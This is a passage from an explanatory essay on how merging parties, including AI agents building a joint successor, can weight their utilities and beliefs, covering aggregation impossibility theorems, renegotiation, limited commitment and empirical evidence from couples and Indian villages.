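The parties can't, in general, avoid the bets by pooling their beliefs and utilities separately and giving both to an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group accepts any probability on which all members agree, and that the result is always Pareto optimal. Under these conditions, the group must adopt one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

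Mongin reached similar dictatorial conclusions from the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derive an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its choices. The rain example shows where the conflict lies. An efficient plan has to trade A's utility against B's at weights of 9:1 if it rains and 1:9 if it doesn't. But an agent of Savage's kind values a given division of the resource the same in any weather, so it has only one exchange rate. The two rates can coincide only if A and B have the same beliefs, or if one of them has no weight at all. (If they had the same utility function there would be nothing to trade, and averaging their beliefs would be fine.)

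One solution is to let the successor's utility function depend on the weather. Mongin and Pivato reject this because it makes the group's probabilities meaningless. Doubling the utility of everything that happens in the rain affects choices in the same way as doubling the odds of rain. This is a serious objection if you want to know what a group believes, but A and B don't need to know that. They want a successor that carries out a plan they both like, and Critch's successor does so by valuing the same division differently in different weather.

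### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A deeper objection to the bet on rain is that at least one of A and B would be better off without it, whatever the true probability of rain. Their utilities add up to 1.104 with the bet, whether or not it rains, and to 1.414 with an even split. They agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" and argued that a group needn't respect it.

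Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Both assign a utility of 1 to winning and 0 to not fighting, but losing is worth −5 to the first and 0 to the second. Each is 85% sure that he would win. The duel is therefore worth 0.1 to the first and 0.85 to the second, so both want to fight. If we average their utilities and their beliefs, however, the duel is worth −0.75.

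The story comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, who proposed that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when those preferences don't depend on disputed probabilities. Under this weaker condition, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. This result is a principled defence of the kind of successor that Dai's AIs refuse to build.

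When new information arrives, though, the group's choice can depend on whether it averages its members' beliefs before or after they update. In Dietrich's version of the story, the second gentleman may have a superior weapon, and then everyone learns that he doesn't. If the group averages the beliefs once and then updates the average, the duel is worth 0.08 and the group wants it. If the members update first and the group averages their new beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group still refuses. The parties would have to decide whether to pool their beliefs once or after every piece of news, much as they have to decide whether to bargain once or repeatedly.

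Dietrich proves that with at least three possible states, the conflict disappears only if the group multiplies its members' probabilities instead of adding them. The proof assumes, among other things, that the group follows unanimous preferences whenever its members agree on all probabilities. For two equal members, the group takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state and rescales the results to add up to 1. Both orders then give the same answer. But before the news, this group also refuses a duel that both gentlemen want and wouldn't open Dai's safe.

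Which approach is better depends on who is choosing. A government with good evidence about the weather can reasonably refuse to let two citizens ruin themselves betting on it, but a merger has no such third party. If A and B are offered a successor that ignores their disagreement, each will expect to do better with one that bets on it, and each can veto the merger.

Recent work suggests that the parties can't easily avoid the problem by being less sure of their beliefs. Suppose that each party considers a range of probabilities plausible and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good under all of them. Earlier work showed that a group can then respect everyone's preferences, as long as there is some probability that all the parties find plausible. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows the parties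 to consider some probabilities more plausible than others. The group must then ignore someone if the parties differ even slightly on what is *most* plausible.

Sharing a range of plausible probabilities may not be enough either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider two politicians, Ann and Bob, who must choose between the status quo, worth 0 to both, and a reform. In one state the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it's the reverse. Both think the probability of Ann's good state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each expects 10 from the reform at the end of the range that suits them. But their utilities from the reform add up to −40 in either state, so a group that has to withhold judgment whenever all its members do can't rank the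 options by that sum. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, in general, such a group must let one member's goals decide everything unless it serves only members who share a single, precise probability.

These theorems show when a group can't satisfy every condition exactly, but they don't measure how much the parties lose. If A thinks the probability of rain is 0.51 and B thinks it is 0.49, betting on rain in the square-root example raises each party's expected utility by only 0.02%. On a straight frontier, the gain is 2% because they bet the whole resource. So if returns diminish and the disagreement is small, A and B lose almost nothing by using a shared forecast and keeping the weights fixed.

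## When would a party reopen or leave the deal?

Suppose B lost the coin toss, or bet on dry weather and it rained. The successor now gives B less than a new bargain would, so B would like to change the deal. But B needs A's consent, and A has no reason to give it.

The successor's choice is still Pareto optimal after the news, because any outcome that both parties prefer would have a higher weighted sum. So any change that helps B hurts A. This is also true of a successor that has shifted its weights after a bet.

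B's regret therefore changes nothing unless B can take something back or do some damage. Neither party can do so if both have irrevocably handed over everything they own. The earlier calculations of renewed bargaining assumed that both parties get nothing if talks fail, but after an irrevocable handover, the successor stays in charge. For example, if a coin toss has doubled A's productivity, the disagreement point is now the successor's 80–20 split, worth (1.789, 0.447) to A and B. That point is already on the Pareto frontier, so Nash's rule leaves the split unchanged.

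### Threats

A party that hands over its assets but can still sabotage the successor has kept some bargaining power. In Treutlein's example of such power, two players get 3 each without a deal and 4 each under Nash's rule. But player 2 can also take an action that lowers player 1's no-deal payoff by 6 and player 2's own by only 1. If player 2 can commit to taking this action if the talks fail, the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). Nash's rule then gives 4.75 to player 2 and only 2.5 to player 1, who would have had 3 with no deal and no threat.

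Treutlein doubts that such threats should count. Player 2 would have to commit to something that hurts itself, and it seems reasonable for a rational player 1 to refuse to give in. Still, it's safer to build a successor that nobody can sabotage than to rely on everyone refusing to give in to threats.

Parties who keep dividing things between themselves without ever building a successor face this pressure constantly. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two players who divide one unit of a good in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand of at least half, as a union leader does by promising to resign over anything less than a certain raise. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing in that period. If only one player commits, that player gets its demand. If neither does, they use the status quo.

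When past divisions don't affect the status quo, a player who makes a demand always demands the whole unit. With square-root utilities, the players' average utilities then add up to at most 1, compared with 1.414 from an even split. Pei shows that if each division instead becomes the status quo for the next period, patient players with low commitment costs can reach an equilibrium in which both demand exactly half in almost every period. Insisting on half is worth the commitment cost because a player who stays flexible risks setting a bad precedent. In these equilibria, the players would never gain much by agreeing to forget the past, whatever the current status quo.

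### Deals that run over time

Parties rarely hand over control completely. Zaccour's tutorial *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) cites the many court cases between spouses, business partners and countries as evidence that "binding agreements are not so binding".

The differential games in the title are models of partners who keep control of their own actions. These actions gradually change some state of the world, such as a stock of fish or the level of pollution, which determines what everyone can get later. The partners' deal can break down even though they can foresee the whole path and no news surprises them.

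Alain Haurie, in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976), pointed out that a Nash bargain struck at the start of such a game need not be dynamically consistent. Hoof (2020), in *Essays on Cooperation in Differential Games*, splits the problem into two properties that a bargain may lack:

- Subgame individual rationality: at every later moment, each party still expects at least as much from the deal as from going its own way.
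- Time consistency: if the parties bargained again at a later moment, they would reach the same agreement.

A two-day example shows how a bargain can lack both. As in the earlier case, there are two resources and each party is twice as productive with one of them, but now A's better resource arrives today and B's arrives tomorrow. Either party can leave, in which case each keeps a quarter of every remaining unit and the break-up destroys the other half.

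With weights of 1:1, each again gets 2.236 in total, while leaving at the start would give each only 1.5, so both sign. But by tomorrow, A has had its good day. Staying is then worth 0.447 to A and leaving is worth 0.5, so A leaves. If A and B bargained again tomorrow, they would divide the second unit evenly instead of 80–20.

In linear-state games, the state affects everyone's payoffs in proportion to its size, as when each extra tonne of pollution does the same damage. Hoof proved that if the parties to such a game can only choose actions that stay constant over time, none of them will later want to reopen or leave a bargain they would all accept at the start. A larger or smaller state changes a party's payoff by the same amount with or without the deal, so the gains from the deal, and therefore the bargain, stay the same.

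In another of Hoof's games, players eat from a shared, shrinking cake, each consuming a constant fraction of what is left. Here a bargain has both properties only if it maximizes a function that doubles when everyone's gains double. Nash's rule meets this condition because maximizing the product of two gains is the same as maximizing its square root, which doubles when both gains double. But other bargains that the players would accept at the start don't meet it. Hoof concludes that the more complex the game, the fewer bargaining solutions have both properties.

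### Spreading out the payments

A left in the example because its benefits came early. Petrosyan and Yeung, in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, propose to fix this by changing when each party gets paid. Let C_i be party i's total payoff under the deal, V_i(t) what it would get from time t onwards by leaving, and T the length of the deal. At each moment, party i receives

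β_i(t) = (C_i − V_i(0))/T − dV_i/dt

The first term spreads the party's gain from the deal evenly over time. The second pays the party for whatever it loses at that moment in the value of leaving. If we add up the payments from time t to the end, when leaving is worth nothing, the party still has

V_i(t) + (1 − t/T)·(C_i − V_i(0))

to come. This is what it would get by leaving plus a share of its original gain, so it never does better by leaving.

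In the two-day example, each party's gain is 2.236 − 1.5 = 0.736, or 0.368 a day. A receives 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 today and 0.368 + 0.5 = 0.868 tomorrow, and B receives the same amounts in the opposite order. Tomorrow A stays, because it gets 0.868 under the deal and would get 0.5 by leaving.

For this to work, A has to transfer 0.421 units of utility to B today and B has to return them tomorrow, with no loss in either transfer. That's easy if both parties value money in the same way and have enough of it. It's impossible if they have only the resource. To raise B's utility today from 0.447 to 0.868, A would have to give up so much of the resource that its own utility fell by 0.796. Petrosyan and Yeung present their formula for games without transferable payoffs, but it specifies only what each party should receive, and the parties must still be able to make the transfers it requires.

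Parties with transferable payoffs also have to choose when to pay. Engwerda and Reddy, in *A Positioning of Cooperative Differential Games*, say the payments can be made at the start, at the end, on fixed dates or continuously. A party paid in full at the start loses no further payment by leaving, while one paid at the end has to trust the others to pay.

### Bargaining again at every step

If the parties can't make transfers, they can change the weights over time. In 2006, Gerhard Sorger proposed a recursive version of Nash bargaining, in which the parties bargain in every period, knowing they will bargain again in the next. Yeung and Petrosyan, in *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, explain how to compute such an agreement. They first choose weights for the last period that satisfy the agreed rule. Then they work backward to the first period, choosing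 weights for each period while treating the results for later periods as settled.

*An agreeable collusive equilibrium in differential games with asymmetric players* (Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí, 2020) uses weights that depend on the current state, and the parties can bargain again at every moment. *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games* (Marín-Solano, 2022) gives the formula for each party's weight, which is its bargaining power divided by its current gain over the disagreement point. With equal bargaining power, these are the Nash weights, recalculated at every moment.

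The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the 2020 version, the parties never cooperate again, so nobody wants to leave. Marín-Solano points out that this threat isn't credible if the parties could reopen talks the next day. A later version by Castañer and colleagues assumes a failure interrupts cooperation only briefly. That threat is credible, but a party may be worse off in the deal than if nobody had ever cooperated.

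| | A's utility today, tomorrow | B's utility today, tomorrow | Totals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 1:1 | 1.789, 0.447 | 0.447, 1.789 | 2.236, 2.236 |
| New bargain each day, failure is permanent | 1.589, 0.707 | 0.607, 1.414 | 2.296, 2.021 |
| New bargain each day, failure lasts one day | 1.414, 0.707 | 0.707, 1.414 | 2.121, 2.121 |

The table applies both versions to the two-day example. If a break-up is permanent, B has more to lose tomorrow than A, so B makes concessions today. The ratio of A's weight to B's is about 1:1.5 today and 2:1 tomorrow, because A has little left to gain by then.

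Changing the weights reduces efficiency. With fixed weights of 12:11, A would get 2.297 and B would get 2.172, both more than in the middle row. But A would get only 0.479 tomorrow, so A would leave. According to Yeung and Petrosyan, there are often no fixed weights that keep everyone in the deal throughout, but variable weights are efficient only among agreements that satisfy the chosen rule at every stage. They think reaching an agreement matters more than full efficiency.

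Hoof studied a case in which two firms compete for the same customers by advertising, and both could save money by advertising less. No fixed weights make both firms prefer cooperation at every possible division of the market. Cooperation does work if each firm's weight equals the other firm's market share, so a firm loses influence over the joint plan as it wins customers.

Fixed weights can also cause trouble when the parties differ in patience. Suppose A values next year's utility at 0.9 times this year's, and B at 0.8 times. A plan that is efficient today gives B more early on and A more later. After ten years, the plan's relative weight on A has grown by a factor of (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2. If the parties reset the weights to 1:1 every year and discounted the future from that date, they would abandon the plan. Marín-Solano notes that parties who foresee this and plan around it can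 end up with lower joint payoffs than if they had never cooperated. A successor avoids the problem by keeping the original utility functions, including their discount factors, much as Critch's successor keeps track of each party's forecasts.

### Moving the weights only when someone would leave

In the two-day example, a new bargain raised A's utility tomorrow to 0.707, although 0.5 would have been enough to make A stay. Economists who study limited commitment, where a deal binds only as long as everyone prefers staying to leaving, have found a way to keep a party in the deal with a smaller concession.

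In some models of deals that parties can leave, the weights on their utilities stay fixed until one would rather leave, then shift just enough to keep that party in. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall developed this kind of model in 1988 for a firm that insures a worker against swings in the market wage when either can walk away. Narayana Kocherlakota applied similar reasoning in 1996 to two people who share risky incomes with no court to enforce their agreement. In 2002, Ethan Ligon, Thomas and Worrall studied households that insure one another in villages.

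To see why, suppose B can get a utility of e by leaving. The successor should maximize w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B subject to the participation constraint u_B ≥ e. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on the constraint and maximize

w_A·u_A + (w_B + λ)·u_B

If B would stay anyway, λ is zero and the weights don't change. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to raise u_B to e. Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon generalized this to deals that last many periods, in which a party's current weight is its starting weight plus the sum of its λs so far.

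Consider again the case where a coin decides whose productivity doubles. Fixed weights give the unlucky party 20% of the resource, worth 0.447. If it can leave with a quarter of the resource, worth 0.5, the successor has to raise its share to 25%. The lucky party then gets 2√0.75 = 1.732. By the share formula, the unlucky party's relative weight w must satisfy

(2/w)² = 0.75/0.25

so w rises from 1 to 1.155. Before the toss, each party expects (1.732 + 0.5)/2 = 1.116, compared with 1.118 if nobody could leave. The loss is tiny because, at the 80–20 split, a little more of the resource is worth the same to both parties.

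| Share a party can take when leaving | Unlucky party's share | Its relative weight | What each party expects before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 20% | 1 | 1.118 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.155 | 1.116 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.309 | 1.111 |
| 40% | 40% | 1.633 | 1.091 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1.061 |

If the parties bargained again after the toss, they would split the resource evenly in every row, since both can leave with the same share. They would expect 1.061 however weak their alternatives were. Under limited commitment, they expect that little only if each can leave with half of the resource.

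When leaving gives a quarter of the resource, the lucky party would also leave if its share fell below 25%, which happens when the unlucky party's relative weight goes above 3.46. Both parties therefore stay when that weight is between 1.155 and 3.46. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall describe the best deal using such intervals, one for each state. The old weight stays the same if it lies inside the current state's interval, and otherwise moves to the nearest end.

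In a long relationship, a party whose weight has risen keeps the higher weight until the other party threatens to leave. This takes a smaller concession than giving the party everything it needs to stay at once. The prospect of future cooperation also makes leaving less attractive. Suppose A and B toss the coin again every day, and whoever leaves must stay out for good. By staying, the unlucky party loses 0.053 today but gains 0.368 on average every day after that. If tomorrow counts at least 13% as much as today, and each later day loses value at the same rate, nobody ever leaves and the weights can stay at 1:1. If a party could leave today and return tomorrow, the successor would have to give it the full 25%.

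Limited commitment also gives a different answer from renewed bargaining when only B's alternative improves. When B found another partner who would give it 0.5, a new bargain would have raised its utility from 0.707 to 0.843. Under limited commitment, B gets nothing extra, because A knows that B would lose by leaving. B's share rises only if its alternative is worth more than 0.707. The answers differ because renewed bargaining assumes that the old deal ends if the talks fail, while under limited commitment the old deal continues until someone leaves.

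Participation constraints also protect parties from corner solutions. Suppose both parties' returns are linear and their weights are fixed and equal. If A becomes 1% more productive, A gets everything. If B could leave with a quarter, it must get a quarter to stay. Changing the weights can't ensure this by itself, because B gets nothing until its weight reaches 1.01 times A's, and at that point every division has the same weighted sum. The successor therefore also needs an explicit instruction to give B a quarter.

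### When a proposal reveals too much

So far both parties have seen the same news. If they learn things privately, the successor has to rely on their reports, and a unanimous vote to change the plan becomes possible. Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson, who analysed this problem in 1983, call a decision rule durable if the parties, each knowing its own private information, would never unanimously agree to replace it, and some efficient rules aren't durable.

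An example close to one of theirs shows why. A successor that weights A's and B's utilities 1:1 must choose between X, Y and Z. A knows whether it favours X or Z, and B knows whether Z would harm B. A is equally likely to favour X or Z, and Z has an independent one-half probability of harming B.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it favours X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, if it favours Z | 0 | 4 | 9 |
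| B, if Z is harmless | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, if Z is harmful | 2 | 1 | −8 |

The successor can do no better than to choose Y if B reports that Z is harmful, and A's favourite if B reports that Z is harmless. When A favours X and Z is harmful, this plan gives both parties Y even though they prefer X, but the risk of ending up with Y keeps B honest. When Z is harmless, an honest B gets X or Z with equal odds, for an average of 1, and lying would get it Y, which is also worth 1. If the successor chose X whenever A favoured it, B would always claim that Z was harmful.

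Now suppose A learns that it favours X. The plan gives it 1.5 on average, so A proposes that they scrap the plan and choose X. B can believe that A favours X, because A would never make this proposal if it favoured Z. X is B's favourite too, so B agrees.

A does worse when it makes no proposal, because B then knows that A favours Z and reports that Z is harmful whether or not this is true. The successor chooses Y, and A gets 4 instead of the 6.5 it would have averaged under the plan. Before A knows what it will favour, it expects 4 if the parties cannot reopen the plan and 3 if they can. B expects 1 and 1.5 respectively. A would therefore want a successor that refuses later changes even when both parties ask for them.

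Holmström and Myerson also proved that a durable efficient rule always exists. The parties could choose such a rule, but it may divide the gains differently from the one they would have picked if they could prevent later votes.

### Leaving as a group

With three or more parties, a subgroup can leave without asking the rest. Treutlein shows that this can undo a Nash bargain even when everyone gains from it. In Treutlein's example, each party can produce 3 units of utility for itself, so without a deal each gets 3. Instead, parties 1 and 2 can each choose an action that gives both of them 2.5 or one that gives all three parties 2. Party 3 can give parties 1 and 2 at most half a unit each.

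Nash's rule gives the three parties 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. Party 3 gains the most, although it contributes the least, because the others can help it easily. But if parties 1 and 2 leave together and each choose the action that benefits them both, they get 5 each whatever party 3 does. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has the same problem, since it also favours party 3.

A subgroup's departure is a serious threat only if the subgroup would hold together. Engwerda and Reddy call a departure credible if no smaller group within the subgroup would want to break away in turn. The pair passes this test because either member alone could count on only 3.

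No subgroup can improve on the outcome (5, 5, 3), but party 3 gains nothing from it. Treutlein proves that when contributions are additive, as they are here, at least one stable outcome exists if parties that leave expect the worst from the others, short of deliberate threats. If they expect the others to return to pursuing their own interests, there may be no stable outcome.

In Treutlein's example of this, the three parties get 5, 5 and 15 on their own. Party 3 gets 15 because it benefits when parties 1 and 2 pursue their separate goals. A merger of all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone. But parties 1 and 2 also share a goal, and by pursuing it together they can get 8 each, which leaves party 3 with 5. Parties 1 and 2 won't accept less than 8 each, and party 3 won't accept less than 15, but no outcome gives all three that much.

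Party 3 is overestimating its alternative. If the other two pair up anyway, party 3 gets 5 by staying out, and the outcome (8, 8, 5) is stable. Its 5 is a third of what it had before anyone considered merging.

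## Do real partnerships keep fixed weights?

Married couples and neighbours in farming villages also pool resources before they know how things will turn out. Economists often describe such a group as maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They use data on earnings, spending and working hours to check whether the weights stay the same when one member's prospects change. Nobody writes these weights down, so economists have to infer them from what each person ends up with.

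Researchers distinguish three patterns: fixed weights (full commitment), a new bargain every period (no commitment), and the limited commitment described earlier, in which the weights change only to keep someone from leaving.

### How to tell the patterns apart

Suppose a couple divides its income so that A spends c_A and B spends c_B. As before, the weighted sum is largest when another dollar counts equally in either partner's hands. In terms of marginal utility u′, the extra utility from one more dollar, this means

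u_A′(c_A) / u_B′(c_B) = w_B / w_A

With fixed weights, the right-hand side is constant, so the ratio of the partners' marginal utilities must be the same in good years and bad. A raise for either partner may lead both to spend more, but how they divide the spending can't depend on who got the raise.

*Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) explains the patterns by assuming each spouse's utility is the logarithm of their spending. Marginal utility is then one divided by spending, so fixed weights give each spouse a constant share of the couple's income.

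Suppose A and B are such a couple, with weights of 1:1 and earnings of $50,000 each. A's earnings double for one year and fall back the next, and the couple plans only for these two years. A spouse who leaves can't come back, and keeps the equivalent of only 90% of their own earnings because living apart costs more. If the couple instead bargains from scratch every year, they spend any year in which they can't agree living apart, at the same cost.

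| Spending in thousands of dollars | Year of A's raise (A, B) | Year after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 75.0, 75.0 | 50.0, 50.0 |
| Limited commitment | 77.9, 72.1 | 52.0, 48.0 |
| New Nash bargain every year | 97.6, 52.4 | 50.0, 50.0 |

If the weights stayed at 1:1, A would leave, because $90,000 followed by $45,000 is worth more to A than $75,000 followed by $50,000. Under limited commitment, A's share rises to 52% in both years, just enough to keep A from leaving. A new bargain gives A 65% in the good year and 50% in the next.

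Full commitment is therefore the only pattern in which current news can't change the split, and limited commitment is the only one in which old news still can. In the second year, A and B earn the same again, so A gets more than half only under limited commitment, if last year's raise still counts.

### Couples in the United States and Japan

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, built a formal test of commitment from two models of how a couple spreads its spending over time. In one, the couple's decisions are always efficient as judged on the day they formed the household, while in the other, the spouses can't commit. Each model produces Euler equations, which link spending in one period to expected spending in the next. The full-commitment equations are a special case of the no-commitment equations, so Mazzocco tests whether the additional terms in the latter help explain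 what couples do.

Mazzocco used US consumption data to reject full commitment, the hypothesis that couples keep fixed weights. In *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) list two later studies that reached the same conclusion, one using inheritances received by older American couples and the other using a pension reform in Japan.

These results rule out fixed weights but don't show what couples do instead. Current news should change the weights whether couples bargain afresh or adjust only to keep someone from leaving (limited commitment). Economists often took the rejections of fixed weights as evidence for limited commitment, but Theloudis and colleagues point out that tests based on current news alone can't support that conclusion.

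In *Household Sharing and Commitment*, Lise and Yamada (2014) concluded that spouses fully insure each other against small wage surprises but renegotiate after large ones. They used a Japanese survey that followed couples over time and recorded each spouse's own spending, leisure, paid work and housework. Across couples, the weight on the wife's utility depended strongly on how much she could earn relative to her husband. An unexpected change in relative wages within a couple affected her weight about half as strongly, and the effect was statistically significant only for large changes.

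Limited commitment predicts this, because a small raise seldom makes leaving attractive. But the effects of small surprises are also harder to detect, so a survey of ordinary size might pick up only the effects of large ones, even if the weights moved a little after every surprise.

### Do old raises still count?

Theloudis and colleagues therefore looked at wage news from earlier years. They followed married American couples in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviewed families every two years from 1999 to 2019. Both spouses were between 21 and 65 and had paid work. Since surveys rarely show which spouse consumes what, they used working hours, on the assumption that a spouse with more influence gets more leisure. They removed the part of each wage change they could predict from characteristics such as age and education, and treated the rest as news.

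Spouses who had received a raise two years earlier tended to work shorter hours, and their partners tended to work longer hours, although the effect on partners was clear only for husbands. Greater wealth doesn't explain the pattern, because it should make both spouses work less, and the researchers controlled for income and wealth. In the simplest version of the test, they rejected both full commitment and no commitment with p-values of 0.001 or less. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis were true.) When they modelled the couples' choices in more detail, the p-values for no commitment rose to 0.025 for husbands and 0.032 for wives.

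But old weights had little effect on later ones. Theloudis and colleagues estimate that a weight 1% higher in one survey round raises the weight in the next by about 0.015%. If the old weight carried over completely, the figure would be 1%. Their formula smooths over the jumps that limited commitment predicts, so it may understate how much carries over. Still, such a low estimate is hard to reconcile with couples usually leaving their weights alone. Couples also vary widely around this average. Many show no sign of bargaining after wage news, which fits full commitment, while others respond strongly.

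Chiappori and colleagues repeated the exercise with 39,804 couples in 15 European countries, using surveys from 2005 to 2019 that followed each household for up to four years. They also included a test that limited commitment could fail. Under standard bargaining theory, a raise should strengthen the bargaining position of the spouse who gets it, so an old raise that made its recipient work longer would count against limited commitment.

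At the 10% significance level, they rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 countries. At the more usual 5% level, they rejected both in eight. They could reject neither in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. They did not reject limited commitment in any country at the 5% level, although Greece was borderline with a p-value of 0.087. But a test can fail to reject a theory because the data are too noisy, and in the United Kingdom the tests rejected none of the three patterns.

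Most of the European evidence also concerns only half of the predicted effect, the fall in the recipient's own hours. There are 30 sets of results, counting husbands and wives separately. An old raise significantly reduced the recipient's own hours in 16 of them and significantly increased them in none. A partner's old raise had a significant effect in only four, and for French husbands the effect was opposite to the prediction. The fall in own hours could also occur without any bargaining, if people work extra hours after a raise and then drift back to normal.

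The estimated bargaining effects are modest in most countries. A 10% wage change alters the weights enough to change working hours in the next period by at most about 1%, though the figure is closer to 3% in Italy and Luxembourg.

A Japanese panel covering 1993 to 2019 shows a similar pattern. In *Effects of wage shocks and saving changes on leisure time*, Belloc, Chiappori and colleagues found that people had more leisure after their own past raises, and that wives had less when their husbands had just received a raise.

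### What else could move a couple's weights?

If one partner is more patient, an efficient plan shifts spending towards that partner over time, as in the earlier example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. To an observer who assumes equal patience, this looks like a change in the weights. *Consume now or later?* found that allowing partners to differ to a limited extent in patience was enough to account for the choices of 98.4% of the households in a short panel. But a shift caused by patience depends only on the passage of time, so it doesn't explain why the division should respond to an unexpected raise.

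Differing beliefs are harder to rule out. Theloudis and colleagues assume that spouses agree about how likely future events are. If each spouse is instead more confident about their own career than their partner is, their best plan at the wedding is partly a bet, like A and B's bet on rain, and it shifts weight towards whoever gets the raise. A test that uses only current news can't distinguish settling this bet from renegotiating.

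The samples also leave out many of the most informative couples. To measure the effect of an old raise, researchers need couples who stay together for at least three survey rounds, so a couple drops out if a raise leads one spouse to leave before then. *The Price of Breaking Up* (Velilla, Molina and Chiappori, 2025) directly studies the connection between wage changes and break-ups, using a model of limited commitment.

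On balance, the household evidence favours weights that change but still partly reflect the past. The direction of the evidence fits limited commitment better than either alternative, but the American estimate is weak, so households may still do a good deal of fresh bargaining.

### When leaving becomes easier

A raise changes both a couple's income and each spouse's prospects outside the marriage. A change in divorce law is a cleaner test of the threat to leave, because it can alter the terms of leaving without changing anyone's wage.

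Between the late 1960s and the 1990s, many American states moved from mutual-consent divorce, which required both spouses to agree, to unilateral divorce, which either spouse could obtain alone. In *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, Voena (2015) compared states that changed their laws at different times and used the differences to estimate a model of couples' decisions.

In states that divided property equally at divorce, unilateral divorce was associated with higher savings and with lower employment among wives. An earlier version of *Yours, Mine and Ours* estimates the additional increase in savings at about 20% relative to a comparison group of states. Voena interprets the fall in employment as a transfer to wives who had a smaller share of the household's resources than their husbands. Such a wife could now leave with half the property, so her husband had to offer her more to stay, and she could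 take part of it as leisure.

This is strong evidence against fixed weights, since couples who married under the old law changed their behaviour when leaving became easier. It is weaker evidence that couples have limited commitment rather than bargain afresh. Voena's model assumes that unilateral divorce leads to limited commitment, and a better alternative to the marriage would also help the wife in a new bargain. Some couples may also have saved more simply because they thought divorce had become more likely.

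The effect may be smaller now. In a summary of the study, the American Economic Association (2015) noted that newlyweds' earnings had become much more equal since the 1970s, so the right to leave without the other's consent might matter less to them.

### Sharing risk in Indian villages

Farmers have a different reason to pool resources. One family may fall ill or lose its crop in a year when its neighbours do well. Townsend notes in *Consumption Insurance* that household incomes within a village or region move together much less than people tend to think, so neighbours have plenty of risk to share.

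The test for villages is the same as for couples, but with more parties. If a village maximizes a weighted sum of household utilities with fixed weights, each household's weight times its marginal utility is the same for every household, and depends on how much the whole village has to consume. So once we know the village's total, a household's own harvest should not help us predict its consumption. A household with a large weight consumes more than its neighbours every year, whether or not its own harvest was good.

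Townsend's *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (1994) tested this in three poor villages in India's semi-arid south. A household's consumption moved with the village average, and its own income, sickness or unemployment had little further effect. The statistical test still rejected full insurance, but Townsend called the model a "surprisingly good benchmark". In one village, landless people seemed less well insured than their neighbours.

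This comes closer to fixed weights than any other evidence from real partnerships. But steady consumption doesn't prove that households shared, because a household can save grain or money in good years and use it in bad ones. Errors in the income data would also make consumption seem to depend less on income than it does.

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) tries to explain why a household's own income affects its consumption even though everyone wants as much insurance as possible. Under limited commitment, a household with a very good harvest may prefer to keep its crop and do without the village's help in future, so the others have to let it keep more.

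"Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment" tests its model with data from three Indian villages. The limited-commitment model fully explained how consumption responded to income over time, which a full-commitment model could not, but it failed to explain how consumption was distributed across households.

Hidden behaviour could produce a similar response to income. If neighbours can't tell whether a crop failed because of bad luck or lack of effort, full insurance removes much of the reason to work hard. A sensible arrangement would then make each household bear part of its own losses, even if nobody could leave. Theloudis and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover models with private information and moral hazard (the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the loss). The village evidence therefore favours weights that are nearly fixed but change under pressure,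 though the threat to leave need not be the only source of that pressure.

### Second thoughts about a fair lottery

In laboratory experiments, people sometimes want to revise a plan even when nobody threatens to leave. Suppose someone divides 12 lottery tickets between two people, and one ticket will win a prize. Giving each person six is fair at the outset. Before the draw, four of the first person's tickets turn out to be blanks, leaving that person with two tickets that could still win and the other with six. Keeping the original division respects the equal chances they started with, while moving two good tickets to the first person makes their chances equal again.

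*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) studied this conflict between fairness before and after uncertainty resolves. The most common pattern among subjects was to choose the ex ante fair option before the uncertainty resolved and switch to the ex post fair one afterwards, in effect granting the second toss that Machina's parent refuses.

Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations for the switch. If people care only about consequences, the switch is dynamically inconsistent, and someone who foresees it may want to be bound in advance. But people may instead follow a moral rule, such as treating everyone equally as things stand at the time, which they can apply consistently before and after the news. They would then have no reason to want a binding plan and might well object to a successor that can't be changed.

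Of the three patterns, the subjects' choices most resemble bargaining afresh, because the subjects switch based on the present position and ignore the chances people had before. But a preference for fairness isn't a bargain, since an impartial person can make the switch alone, while A and B would both have to agree to it.

### Spouses and villagers keep their exits

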